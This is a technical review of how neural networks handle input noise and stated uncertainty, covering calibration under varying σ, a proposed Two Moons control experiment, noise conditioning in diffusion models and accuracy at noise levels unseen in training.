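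The figure caption identifies ensembles as the one method that still reacted to σ, but the text identifies Flipout. The text also attributes "high output uncertainty" to the insensitive methods, whereas the caption and the conclusions describe high confidence. High confidence is almost certainly the intended meaning, because the later warning about overconfident networks depends on it. The contradiction over ensembles and Flipout is harder to resolve. It matters because the same sentence of the text describes Flipout as always miscalibrated compared with the other methods. If the text is right, the one method that still reacted to σ was also the worst calibrated.

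### What the second channel contained

According to the methods section, the value channel received the original data point, and the uncertainty channel received an array of the same size drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the experiment followed this description, σ had no effect on the value or the label. This is the theoretical case of a clean value with σ attached, in which a network is right to ignore the uncertainty channel.

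Training at more levels should then make a network less sensitive, because it trains on more examples in which large numbers in the second channel make no difference. Such a network should also cope with σ above its training range, since a channel that it has learned to ignore can't affect its predictions. Its high confidence would be justified and its ECE low. This matches what Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich report for most methods, which became very confident and less miscalibrated. It would also explain why Flipout, which still reacted to σ, was badly calibrated, although Flipout may have been a poor fit for other reasons. It had the lowest accuracy on the Fashion-MNIST training and test pictures.

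A second difficulty is that, as described, the networks receive draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ instead of σ itself. A real instrument would report its margin of error as a positive number, whereas a draw is negative half the time and only loosely related to σ. On Two Moons the network gets two draws per point. A draw falls between −0.1 and 0.1 38% of the time at σ = 0.2 and 4% of the time at σ = 2.0, and an estimate of σ² from two draws has a relative error of 100%. Fashion-MNIST supplies 784 draws, which reduces the error to about 5%, but the network must still learn to combine them and disregard their signs. So even if σ had mattered for the label, the Two Moons networks would have had only a rough indication of it.

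Other passages suggest that the values themselves were noisy. In their conclusions, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich describe injecting Gaussian noise into the data sets and testing on data with high noise. Earlier work from the same group also suggests this. In *Unified Uncertainties*, Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich (2024) calculated how input uncertainty passes through a network instead of having the network learn it, and with their Two Moons figure they describe classification as getting harder as σ increases.

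If Gaussian noise is added to the coordinates of otherwise clean moons, the classes overlap so much that the best possible accuracy is about 71% at σ = 1 and 62% at σ = 2. A network with confidence near 1 at σ = 2 would then have an ECE of at least about 0.38, however it was trained. At the same confidence, an ECE well below that is possible only if the values were clean or nearly so. High confidence with lower miscalibration at high σ therefore favours the methods section's account, but doesn't prove it, because "less miscalibrated" is a relative statement and the authors call their ECE results inconclusive overall. The code that filled the two channels would settle the question. The authors used a public library, Keras-Uncertainty, for the Bayesian layers, but it would not show what data they passed to the networks.

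### Why ensembles might lose confidence anyway

If the best response to the second channel was to ignore it, a plausible explanation for the drop in the ensembles' confidence after single-level training is that training left the weights on that channel largely undetermined. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich do not propose this explanation, and their experiments don't test it, but it accounts for several of their results.

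Networks start with random weights, and training changes a weight only if that lowers the loss. At σ = 0.2 the numbers in the uncertainty channel are small, so a useless weight on them adds little to the loss and training can leave it in place. At σ = 2.0 the numbers are ten times larger, and so is the weight's effect. These leftover weights push each ensemble member's output in a direction that depends on its random start.

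A simple calculation shows how this could work. Take a point whose class is clear from its value, and let one network's log-odds for the correct class be 4 + bs. Here s is a number in the uncertainty channel and b is the leftover weight. Four ensemble members with different b then assign these probabilities to the correct class:

| Leftover weight b | At s = 0.2 | At s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
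| 1 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| −1 | 0.978 | 0.881 |
| −3 | 0.968 | 0.119 |
| Ensemble average | 0.980 | 0.749 |

At s = 0.2 the four networks are almost indistinguishable. At s = 2 the last one picks the wrong class with a confidence of 0.88. Individually, the four networks average 0.94 confidence and 75% accuracy, so a typical plain network is overconfident. The ensemble's confidence falls to 0.75 because its members disagree. But its prediction is still correct, so in this example the lower confidence is also a calibration error.

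The same example shows why adding noise levels could remove the effect. With b = 3 or b = −3, the expected training loss at σ = 0.2 is 0.022, compared with 0.018 for a network with no leftover weight. This difference is so small that training does little to correct it. At σ = 0.8 the loss is 0.130, about seven times as high as without the leftover weight, so training pushes b towards zero. Once b is close to zero, the network's predictions also hardly change at σ = 2, a level not used in training.

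Flipout could lose confidence for a similar reason, because weights that barely affect the training loss can keep wide distributions. Large numbers in the uncertainty channel would then make its outputs vary from run to run. Monte Carlo dropout runs would probably disagree less, because they all share one set of trained weights, including the leftover ones. This explanation also fits the regression results. Leftover weights in separately trained networks point in different directions, which widens an ensemble's predicted spread but largely cancels in its mean. A single Flipout network has only one set of central weights, which could shift its mean.

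On this account, the ensembles were reacting to an unfamiliar number. That behaviour is useful, and it is an example of model uncertainty, but it doesn't show that they had learned what σ means. They might react the same way to any other channel that was irrelevant in training, such as room temperature, if its values became ten times larger.

This explanation fits the text better than it fits the caption, which lists ensembles as the exception after training on several levels. If ensembles still lost confidence after training at five levels, either some leftover weight became noticeable between 0.8 and 2.0, or they had learned something about σ after all. Repeated training runs, tested at noise levels inside and outside the training range, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

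### The risk in a network that ignores σ

Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich warn that steady confidence defeats one purpose of Bayesian networks, which is to filter out anomalous inputs by rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold.

Their concern is reasonable even if the values in the experiment were clean. Suppose an engineer trains a two-input network on carefully measured values and then connects it to a cheap sensor. The sensor reports a value with a margin of error of 2, and the value really is wrong by about that much. The network learned to ignore the second channel, so it classifies the value with full confidence, which was justified on the training data but is dangerous with this sensor. It would have learned to be less confident only if its training data had contained errors of the stated size.

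The engineer could instead simply reject any measurement whose stated margin is too large before it reaches the network. A network that used σ correctly would be more useful in intermediate cases, because it could accept an uncertain measurement far from the class boundary and reject an equally uncertain one close to it. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich do not establish whether their networks can learn to do this, because under the design in the methods section the training data would have contained nothing from which to learn it. They describe their study as small and mostly observational.

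### A control experiment

Two Moons suits a follow-up because one can calculate the right confidence from the shape of the moons and the distribution of the noise. For example, if a measured value lies at the top of the upper moon, the measurement error is Gaussian and the classes are equally common, the probability that the point belongs to the upper moon is 0.99 at σ = 0.2, 0.70 at σ = 1 and 0.56 at σ = 2.

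The experiment would train otherwise identical networks on four versions of the data, with the same list of σ values in each of the first three:

| Value channel | Second channel | Correct response to a higher number in the second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | σ | None |
| Noise added at σ | σ | Mean confidence falls, to about 0.71 at σ = 1 and 0.62 at σ = 2 |
| Noise added at σ | A level picked at random, unrelated to the noise | None |
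| Clean | An irrelevant number on the same scale as σ | None |

The second channel should contain σ itself. If it contained the random draw added to the value, a network could subtract that draw and recover the clean point, and high confidence would again be correct.

Only the second version of the data properly tests whether networks can use a stated uncertainty. If networks trained on it at several levels lower their confidence to about the calculated values, while those trained on the first version stay confident, the insensitivity that Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich found most likely came from their data. If networks trained on the second version also stay near full confidence at σ = 2, they will be seriously wrong, because no classifier can be right much more than 62% of the time at that level. There is some reason to expect the first outcome, because other two-input networks have benefited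 from a stated uncertainty that matched real errors in the data.

The first and fourth versions test whether the ensembles lose confidence because the value in the second channel is unfamiliar. The networks would train only at σ = 0.2 in the first version and with an irrelevant number of the same size in the fourth. The experimenter would then raise the second channel to 2.0 in both. If the ensembles lose about as much confidence with the irrelevant number as with σ, their reaction comes from unfamiliarity. The third version shows how networks behave when the noise is real but the stated level is uninformative. They should learn to ignore the stated level and base their confidence only on the measured value.

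Each condition needs perhaps 20 training runs from different random starts, since leftover weights differ between starts. The networks are tiny, so this would take little compute. The experiment should measure accuracy at every σ and include one set of networks trained over the whole range up to 2.0. Without that set, a failure at high σ could come from either the limited training range or an inability to use σ.

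## Experiments in which networks do use the noise level

Several groups have trained networks on data in which the noise was real and changed the right answer, and those networks generally learned to use the noise level. Some experiments supply this level, σ, as an extra input, and others leave the network to infer it.

### Measurements with known errors

Rodrigues, Abramo and Hirata (2023), in *The information of attribute uncertainties*, modelled their data on a telescope survey. Such a survey measures an object's brightness at a series of wavelengths. Each measurement has its own error bar, which depends on the detector, the night and any bright sources nearby, and cannot be inferred from the measured values.

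The task was to tell curves that bend upwards from curves that bend downwards, using 20 points per curve. Curvature averaged +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Each point received Gaussian noise with standard deviation σᵢ = gᵢσ₀, where σ₀ sets the overall noise and gᵢ varies at random. In the main setting, σ₀ was 0.5 and g ranged from 0.1 to 1.1, so the noise standard deviations within one curve ranged from 0.05 to 0.55. The noise level varied between the points of a single input, whereas in mixed-noise training it usually varies between inputs.

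Knowing the errors helps because a good fit gives precise points more weight. Let ḡ be the middle of the range of multipliers and Δg half its width. Relative to data in which every point has the average error, the variance of the estimated curvature changes by a factor of

$$1-\frac{\Delta g^2}{\bar g^2}\ \text{ with weights,} \qquad 1+\frac{\Delta g^2}{3\bar g^2}\ \text{ without them.}$$

In the main setting, these factors are 0.31 and 1.23, and the standard error of the curvature is 0.50 with weights and 1.00 without. The value of 0.50 is an ideal case because it averages over all patterns of errors, and a particular curve may have its precise points in unhelpful places.

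Rodrigues and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input, on 200,000 curves and tested them on 100,000 others. One network received only the measurements. The others also received the 20 errors as a list after the measurements, as a second channel aligned with them point by point, or as a picture in which each measurement becomes a column containing a bell curve as wide as its error.

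At very low and very high σ₀, all the networks did equally well because the task was either easy or hopeless. In between, the networks that received the errors were nearly as accurate as a weighted least-squares fit, and the network without them was less accurate. Rodrigues and colleagues print the difference in accuracy as about 0.8 at σ₀ = 0.8 and about 0.4 at σ₀ = 1.6. A difference of 0.8 is impossible with two equally common classes, because guessing already gives an accuracy of 0.5. If a zero is missing after the decimal point in both figures, the differences were about 8 and 4 percentage points. Larger training sets did not eliminate the difference.

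Listing the errors after the measurements worked slightly less well than the other two forms of the extra input, presumably because a filter that covers only a few neighbouring numbers cannot easily match a measurement with an error 20 places away.

Two variations support the explanation that the errors helped by acting as weights. When the range of g shrank, so that all points had similar errors, the advantage shrank too. When the noise followed a Poisson distribution, which describes random counts, all the networks had nearly the same accuracy. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so a count of 9 already implies an error of about 3, and stating the error adds no information.

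Another test used a public data set with three classes of waveform and 21 points per curve. The original data have the same noise everywhere, so Rodrigues and colleagues generated a version in which g varied between 0.3 and 1.3. Again, the networks that received the errors did better.

All these tests used the same noise settings in training and testing. They show that networks can use a stated σ, but not that they can use values outside their training range.

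### Did confidence follow the errors?

Because the curves come from a known formula, Rodrigues and colleagues could calculate a reference probability for each one. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws many possible curves in proportion to how well they fit the data, and counted the share that bent the right way. Then they compared these probabilities with the networks' outputs. The table gives the mean squared difference:

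| Range of g | Measurements only | Errors in a second channel | Errors in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.0059 | 0.0052 | 0.0026 |
| 0.1 to 1.1 | 0.0386 | 0.0087 | 0.0064 |

When the errors were similar at every point, even the network without σ tracked the reference well. When the errors varied widely from point to point, its outputs had almost no relation to the reference. The typical difference was then 0.20 (the square root of 0.0386), compared with 0.09 for the network with a second channel.

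Rodrigues and colleagues computed these values after correcting the raw outputs, which were more extreme than the reference probabilities p. The raw outputs roughly followed the curve p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 0.70 into 0.84, and the correction inverts that curve.

The extreme outputs may well be right, even though they look overconfident. The reference calculation treated all curvatures between −3 and 3 as equally likely in advance, but in the training data they cluster around +1 and −1, and a network can learn this. For example, if a curve's estimated curvature is 0.26 with a standard error of 0.5, the reference probability is 0.70, but the posterior probability under the actual distribution of curves is 0.84, the same as the raw output. So the networks with σ were probably better calibrated than a direct comparison with the reference suggests. Plotting accuracy against confidence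 would show how well calibrated they were.

Rodrigues and colleagues also describe the network without σ as overconfident. But it could still be calibrated over all curves taken together, like the two-class network trained on both levels without σ.

An earlier application of the same techniques classified quasars, stars and galaxies in a realistic simulated catalogue from a survey with many narrow colour filters. Real objects usually have no simple formula for their expected brightness at each wavelength, so an astronomer would have to check calibration against objects of known type, ideally in separate groups with small and large error bars.

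### Cue combination without a stated σ

Orhan and Ma trained ordinary networks on nine tasks from perception research without giving them the noise level. The only feedback was the true value or the correct class, never a probability. The inputs were simulated nerve cells. Each cell responds most strongly to one preferred stimulus, and its number of spikes (electrical pulses) varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution. A gain multiplies the average response of a group of cells. Higher gain means more spikes and a more reliable signal, so gain acts as an inverse noise level.

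In cue combination, two groups of cells carry information about the same quantity, such as an object's position as judged by sight and by hearing. Under idealised conditions the best estimate is the average preferred position of all the spikes from both groups:

$$\hat s = \frac{\sum_i \phi_i\,(r_{1i}+r_{2i})}{\sum_i (r_{1i}+r_{2i})}$$

Here φᵢ is the preferred position of cell i, and r₁ᵢ and r₂ᵢ are its spike counts in the two groups.

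Suppose the visual cells fire 30 spikes with an average preferred position of 10°, and the auditory cells fire 10 spikes with an average of 14°. The best estimate is (30 × 10 + 10 × 14)/40 = 11°, which gives sight three times the weight of hearing. If each cell's response has a width of 10°, an estimate from N spikes has a standard deviation of 10°/√N, which is 1.8° for sight, 3.2° for hearing and 1.6° for the weighted combination. Averaging the two cues equally would give 12° with a standard deviation of 1.8°, the same as using sight alone.

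Orhan and Ma compared the networks' errors with those of the best possible estimator. For classification they used information loss, which is the average divergence between the network's output and the true posterior, as a percentage of the information that the input carries about the class. This measure tests confidence as well as accuracy.

Small networks did well on both measures. In each of the seven main tasks, Orhan and Ma found a network that came within 10% of the optimum, or within 15% for a task of searching among distractors. Models that treated all inputs as equally reliable did much worse in the tasks where reliability matters. Training the hidden layer was essential. In cue combination, networks with random, fixed hidden-layer weights had more than twice the optimal error.

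The networks also kept information about uncertainty that they were not trained to output. Orhan and Ma trained a network only to give a best estimate from two cues, then froze its hidden layer and connected it to a new network that had to combine those cues with a third. The new network could weight the cues properly only if the frozen layer still contained information about the reliability of the original pair, and it performed close to the optimum.

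### Reliability levels left out of training

To test generalisation, Orhan and Ma trained further networks on only a few gains and tested them on the full set. Four of the tasks show the range of designs:

| Task | Training gains | Test gains |
|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | Both 0.25, or both 1.25 | All 25 pairs of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 |
| Tracking a moving signal | 0.3 or 3 at each step | Any value from 0.3 to 3 |
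| Two-way categorisation | 4.2 | 0.37, 0.9, 1.81, 2.82, 3.57 and 4 |
| Visual search | All items 0.5, or all items 3 | 0.5 or 3 for each item separately |

In most of these tests, the network has to interpolate or cope with new combinations. Categorisation is harder, because the network trained only on very reliable inputs, and some of the test inputs had less than a tenth of their gain. Orhan and Ma report that the networks generalised well in every task.

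Orhan and Ma give the most detail for a version of cue combination with higher gains. They trained the network on just 50 examples, in which both gains were 5 or both were 25, and the two cues always agreed. They tested it on every pair of gains from 5 to 25 in steps of 5, and its error was 10.9% above the optimum. When they made the cues disagree, the weight on each cue changed correctly with the ratio of the gains, although the ratio had always been 1 in training.

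This success is largely due to the kind of noise. If one cell fires three times as often for class A as for class B, another does the reverse, and the classes are equally common, then the log-odds of A are (r₁ − r₂) ln 3, where r₁ and r₂ are the cells' spike counts. Counts of 4 and 1 give a confidence of 0.96. At a lower gain, the counts might be 1 and 0, which give 0.75. The gain does not appear in the formula because unreliable inputs contain fewer spikes, which already lowers the confidence. A network that learns this formula at one gain therefore gives the right confidence at every gain.

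Gaussian noise added to a picture works differently. In the earlier example with two classes and one number x, the log-odds are 2x/σ², so the correct formula changes with σ, and a larger σ makes the input larger in magnitude on average. Orhan and Ma attribute their networks' generalisation partly to the right answer changing little or not at all under some changes of gain, and partly to how such networks behave outside their training range. Their result is therefore weak evidence about noisy photographs.

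### A working-memory model at other noise levels

*Uncertainty Quantification in Working Memory via Moment Neural Networks* (Ma, Lu and Feng, 2024) studied the noise level in training more directly. Its model of short-term memory has to remember an angle, such as the position of a dot on a ring, after the dot disappears. People have some awareness of their mistakes on this task. In an earlier experiment, participants marked the remembered position and drew an arc around it to show their uncertainty, and the length of the arc correlated with the actual error at 0.6 to 0.7.

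A moment neural network calculates each cell's average firing rate and the covariances, which describe how the cells' random fluctuations vary together. Ma and colleagues trained a network of 200 cells on 20 angles, with one noise level in the cells' input currents. The training loss involved only the average rates, so it did not reward accurate uncertainty. They then tested the network on 500 angles, with noise of a random strength in each trial's starting signal, which made some trials harder than others. After a long delay, they read the angle from the average rates and the uncertainty from the covariances.

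The networks' uncertainty correlated with their error about as strongly as it does in people. Setting the correlations between cells to zero weakened this relation considerably. Networks trained with more noise had smaller errors, and their uncertainty predicted those errors better. When the training noise was fixed, more noise in the test increased the errors but also strengthened the relation between uncertainty and error. Ma and colleagues conclude that the network's uncertainty carries over to new noise levels.

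Caution is warranted because the noise enters the network's equations as a variance, so raising it affects the calculated covariances directly, without any learning. The formula in the methods section also gives a covariance rather than a correlation, because it does not divide by the two standard deviations. A covariance can rise merely because errors and uncertainties become larger. The comparison with people suggests that Ma and colleagues did divide by the standard deviations in practice. Even then, a correlation, like the AUROC, does not depend on the overall size of the uncertainties, so it does not test calibration.

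The experiment shows that stronger noise in training does not always make a network's uncertainty less informative. But each network was trained at a single noise level, so the experiment does not test mixed-noise training either.

### Noise conditioning in diffusion models

The largest body of work on networks that handle many noise levels comes from image generation. A diffusion model turns pure noise into a picture over many small denoising steps. The same network performs every step, so it is trained on images ranging from almost clean to almost pure noise. Usually the network also receives the current noise level as an input, encoded as a list of numbers. This is called noise conditioning, and until recently most researchers thought it was necessary.

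Sun and colleagues removed this input from a range of models and retrained them on CIFAR-10. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images; a lower FID is better.

| Model | FID with noise level | FID without |
|---|---|---|
| iDDPM | 3.13 | 5.51 |
| EDM | 1.99 | 3.36 |
| Flow matching, simple solver | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| DDIM, fresh noise at each step | 8.07 | 10.85 |
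| DDIM, no fresh noise | 3.99 | 40.90 |
| uEDM | 2.04 | 2.23 |

Most models became somewhat worse but remained usable. Flow matching, which learns a direction of movement from noise towards images, improved with this solver. The last model, uEDM, is Sun and colleagues' modification of EDM. It removes a scale factor that depends on the noise level, so the network no longer has to estimate that factor.

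One model, DDIM without fresh noise, failed badly, producing recognisable shapes but oversaturated or noisy images. The error in a single step is normally tiny. Sun and colleagues found that, on real images, leaving out the noise level changed the network's ideal output by about a thousandth of its size. But the errors accumulate over the steps, and a bound they calculated from the data and the model's formulas was orders of magnitude higher for DDIM than for the other models. Adding fresh noise at each step steadily improved the results, perhaps because errors in different steps then partly cancel.

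Sun and colleagues also trained a small separate network to estimate the noise level from the image, and gave the main network this estimate instead of the true value. The results were close to those of networks with no noise-level input, as one would expect if those networks in effect make their own estimates, with similarly small errors.

Work from 2026 supports this reading. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of denoisers on photographs of faces and of bedrooms, identical except that only one of each pair received σ. On test images, the two removed noise equally well at all the levels tested. A denoiser that does not receive σ even provides an estimate of it, from the size of what it removes:

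$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\|x - f(x)\|}{\sqrt d}$$

where x is the noisy image, f(x) the denoised one and d the number of values in the image. *What Time Is It?* (2026) takes up the same question for flow matching and attributes the result to the geometry of the data.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also tested what happens when the denoiser is given the wrong σ. If σ is too low, the denoiser leaves some of the noise in the image, and if it is too high, the result is blurred. So a network that receives σ does rely on it. In the standard procedure for generating images, σ follows a fixed schedule and stays above the noise level actually left in the image. Generating images without giving the network σ avoided this mismatch, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues judged by eye that the resulting faces were better.

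These experiments all concern denoisers, which output an image rather than a class probability. Their training also strongly rewards estimating σ, because any error in the estimate affects every pixel. In the earlier two-class example, misjudging σ changed only the confidence and had little effect on the loss.

### Comparing the designs

The experiments can be compared by whether the noise was in the data, whether it changed the right answer, and whether it could be detected from the input.

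| Experiment | Noise in the data? | Right answer depends on noise level? | Level readable from the other inputs? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues, unequal errors | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Stating σ improves accuracy and confidence |
| Same, Poisson noise | Yes | Yes | Yes, from each count | Stating σ adds nothing |
| Orhan and Ma | Yes | Yes, in most tasks | Yes, from the number of spikes | Close to optimal without a stated level |
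| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, from many pixels | Most models work without a stated level |
| Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, by their methods section | No | No | No | Most networks ignore the stated level |

This section omits the working-memory model because its equations include the noise variance explicitly, so the model does not have to estimate it from the input.

The networks used σ when the right answer depended on it and they could obtain its value. The last row contradicts this only if Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich's values were noisy. Even then, their networks received random draws, whereas Rodrigues and colleagues supplied the true σ.

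Even the successful networks may have learned something narrower than uncertainty. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a representation of uncertainty from a representation of something correlated with it, and proposes two tests. The representation should respond to uncertainty from any source, and it should make new tasks easier to learn. Orhan and Ma's frozen hidden layer provides limited evidence of the second kind, since it was useful in a new task. But the number of spikes was the only sign of unreliability in their main experiments, just as the strength of Gaussian noise was for the denoisers. A photograph can also be hard to classify because of blur or fog. If an image classifier's confidence falls under Gaussian noise but stays high on equally difficult blurred images, the classifier has learned to recognise one kind of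 damage, and its confidence cannot be trusted on the others.

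## Accuracy at noise levels and kinds not seen in training

A network trained on photographs with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5 may later encounter noise at a level between those two (such as 0.3), noise at a level beyond them (such as 1.0), or another kind of corruption, such as blur. Published results often combine these cases in one robustness score, but a network can do well in one and fail in another.

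### Matching the training level to the test level

The most systematic comparison of levels is *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, by Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026). They trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on the MNIST digits at 21 levels of corruption, and tested each network at 81 levels. Each pixel had a probability p of being replaced by a random brightness between 0 and 1. So p is the share of pixels that carry no information, and its values are not comparable with those of σ.

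At each test noise level, the most accurate networks were those trained at about the same level, so networks trained on clean images were best only on clean or nearly clean images. But cleaner images are easier for any network to classify, and every network was most accurate on clean images, even if all its training images were heavily corrupted.

The noise level of the test images is often unknown, so Tahmassebpur and colleagues averaged each network's accuracy over all test levels from 0 to 1. The average was highest for a training level of about 0.65, which they recommend when nothing is known about the test images. The average counts all test levels equally, so a much lower training level would presumably work better if the test level is expected to stay below 0.3. Each network was trained at a single noise level, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on a mixture of levels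 would do better than training at 0.65.

### What a network learns from very heavy noise

Networks trained at p = 0.75, where images are almost unrecognisable, still classified 80–90% of clean MNIST digits correctly, and 70–80% of clean images in Fashion-MNIST and in KMNIST, a set of characters from classical Japanese texts.

This happens because averaging over many images removes most of the noise, even when single images are unrecognizable. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. Suppose one pixel is on average 0.2 brighter in sevens than across all digits. At p = 0.9, the corrupted images retain only a tenth of this difference, 0.02. But the random brightnesses largely cancel over 6,000 images, leaving an error of about 0.004 in the average, so the difference is still easy to detect.

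Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived the resulting rule for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. The output of such a network for a new image is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar the new image is to each training image. If the training images are pure noise, none of them is systematically more similar to the new image than the others, and no class has an advantage. A small surviving signal makes each similarity depend slightly on the overlap between the new image and the clean version of the training image. Adding these overlaps within a class gives the overlap with the class average, so the network picks the class i with the largest value of

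$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k\,\big(\bar x_k^{\,i} - \bar x_k\big)$$

where x is the new image, d the number of pixels, x̄ⁱ the average clean image of class i and x̄ the average over all classes. Depth, activation function and noise distribution affect only the constants around this expression. A random background competes with the signal, and the ratio of signal to noise grows as

$$(1-p)^2\, d\, \frac{N}{C}$$

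for N training images in C classes. Going from p = 0.90 to p = 0.95 halves the surviving signal, so it takes four times as many images to compensate.

When p was above about 0.9, networks of finite width agreed closely with the rule. At lower p they departed from it, presumably because enough detail survives for the network to learn more than averages. Class averages work well for centred digits but would help little with photographs in which a dog can stand anywhere, and Tahmassebpur and colleagues caution that accuracy depends on the data set. The rule may also explain part of the benefit of matching training noise to test noise. A network trained only on very heavy noise learns coarse templates, which work less well on nearly clean images than the finer features a network can learn from cleaner examples.

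### Levels between those in training

One experiment by Rusak and colleagues tests noise levels between those used in training, though it was not designed to. They took a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that was already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with half of each batch clean and half at σ = 0.5. The five levels of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C range from σ = 0.08 to 0.38, so they all lie between the two training levels, zero and 0.5. They trained a second network on clean images and those five levels.

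The table shows accuracy on clean images and on ImageNet-C. The third column is calculated from the averages Rusak and colleagues report for all 15 corruptions and for the 12 non-noise corruptions, so rounding could shift it by about half a point.

| Further training | Clean images | Three noise corruptions | Twelve other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 27% | 42.3% |
| Clean and σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 59% | 47.1% |
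| Clean and five lower levels | 76.1% | 65% | 45.2% |

On the noise corruptions, the network trained only at σ = 0.5 gained 32 points, and the network trained on the test levels themselves gained 38. The six-point difference is the benefit of mixing levels in this experiment. Rusak and colleagues conclude that a single well-chosen σ is enough. That is a fair summary of the benchmark as a whole, where the two networks score 49.4% and 49.2%, but the single-σ network does worse on noise and better on the other corruptions.

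The comparison also changes both the number of noise levels and their strength. The single level is higher than every level in the mixture, so its better result on the other corruptions might come from stronger noise rather than from using only one level. Testing a mixture that reaches σ = 0.5 or above would help separate these explanations. Rusak and colleagues also chose σ = 0.5 for its score on ImageNet-C, which probably inflates its result slightly.

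Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) give similar evidence for intermediate noise levels in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*. They trained VGG-19, another standard classifier, to sort photographs into 16 categories. They measured noise by the signal's share of the image, which is 1 for a clean picture and 0 for pure noise. Training on clean pictures together with noisy ones at a single level gave good accuracy over a wide range of levels. The best signal share for the noisy pictures was 0.2, while at 0.1 the task became too hard and learning suffered.

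### The cost on clean images

Jang and colleagues also trained networks at one noise level without any clean pictures. The stronger the training noise, the more noise these networks could tolerate, but the less accurate they were on clean pictures. Jang and colleagues considered this loss of accuracy unacceptable for practical use, but adding clean pictures to the training set largely removed it.

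The ImageNet results are consistent with this. With half of every batch clean, accuracy on clean images fell by 0.2 percentage points after training at σ = 0.5 and did not fall after training on the five lower levels. Both networks started from one that already classified clean images well, which should make accuracy on them easier to preserve. Rusak and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study that trained a different network from scratch, added noise to every image and drew σ uniformly between 0 and a maximum. That study found only a small improvement on corrupted images. The two training methods differ in several ways, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the clean half of the batch alone.

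### Levels beyond those in training

There is little evidence about accuracy on noise stronger than in training. In the experiments on digits, every network became less accurate as the test images became more corrupted, and at high levels of corruption, networks not trained at those levels were less accurate than networks that were. This fits the theory, since training only on weaker noise doesn't teach a network which coarse features remain useful at σ = 1.0.

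Some improvement can still carry over to noise levels outside the training range. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, took six convolutional networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs and trained them further on moderate noise, with signal shares from 0.6 to 1. They stopped when the networks tolerated about as much noise as people did before any practice. In the 2021 study, people reached 50% accuracy at a signal share of 0.26. If the later participants were roughly similar, the networks could recognise many objects in much stronger noise than any in that further training. The experiment had another purpose, and it doesn't show how quickly accuracy fell outside the training range.

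### Another kind of noise

Early results on other kinds of noise were discouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on 16 everyday categories. They distorted the training images with uniform noise, salt-and-pepper noise, blur, reduced contrast, rotation and several other changes. Uniform noise shifts each pixel by an amount drawn evenly from a fixed range, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The strength of each distortion varied at random over the levels used in the tests, so the networks trained on mixed levels and the tests examined transfer between kinds of distortion.

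A network trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion. On other distortions, it was sometimes slightly better than an ordinary network and sometimes worse. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise were close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look very similar to people.

Networks trained on more conditions still did poorly on a kind of noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight conditions each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both did well on the conditions in their training sets but were right only 11–14% of the time on the missing kind of noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

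In the same study, a ResNet-152 trained only on clean images classified almost every picture with strong uniform noise as a bottle, so its errors were not random guesses. It had evidently learned to treat some texture in the noise as evidence for that class.

A network that only compared images with class averages should not fail this way. It would add up contributions from thousands of pixels, so two kinds of independent pixel noise with the same mean and variance would disturb its scores almost equally. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained must therefore have relied on finer features that remain usable under one kind of noise but not the other.

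Two years later, Rusak and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise did help with other corruptions, which they called surprising. Training at σ = 0.5 improved accuracy by 4.8 points on the blur, weather and digital corruptions, a small gain next to the 32 points on noise. They point out that Geirhos's noise was far stronger than theirs.

Training on varied kinds of image edits helped more on those twelve corruptions. AugMix, which combines random chains of image edits, scored 50.4% on them with a network of the same design, compared with 45.2% for Gaussian noise at five levels, but it scored only about 40% on the three noise corruptions. Rusak and colleagues also trained a small second network to find the pixel noise that most often fooled the classifier, so the shape of the noise distribution changed during training while the size of the noise stayed fixed. This classifier scored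 about 65% on noise, matching the one trained on five levels, and 47.7% on the other twelve corruptions. In this case, varying the noise distribution at a fixed strength worked at least as well as training on several levels of Gaussian noise.

### Comparison with people

Jang and colleagues used two kinds of noise. In pixelated Gaussian noise, every pixel varies independently. The other kind has the same balance of coarse and fine structure as a natural photograph, so neighbouring pixels vary together and form cloudy patches. The table gives the signal share at which 20 people and eight ordinary networks reached 50% accuracy. Lower values mean greater tolerance of noise.

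| | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Networks without noise training | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People had more difficulty with correlated noise than with independent noise, while the networks showed the opposite pattern. After training on clean pictures and both kinds of noise, VGG-19 tolerated more noise of either kind than any of the 20 people, and it also did worse with correlated noise, as they did. Its noise threshold for each picture predicted the human threshold better than that of a network trained only on clean pictures, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.24. The correlation between two groups of people was 0.94, so much of human performance remained unexplained.

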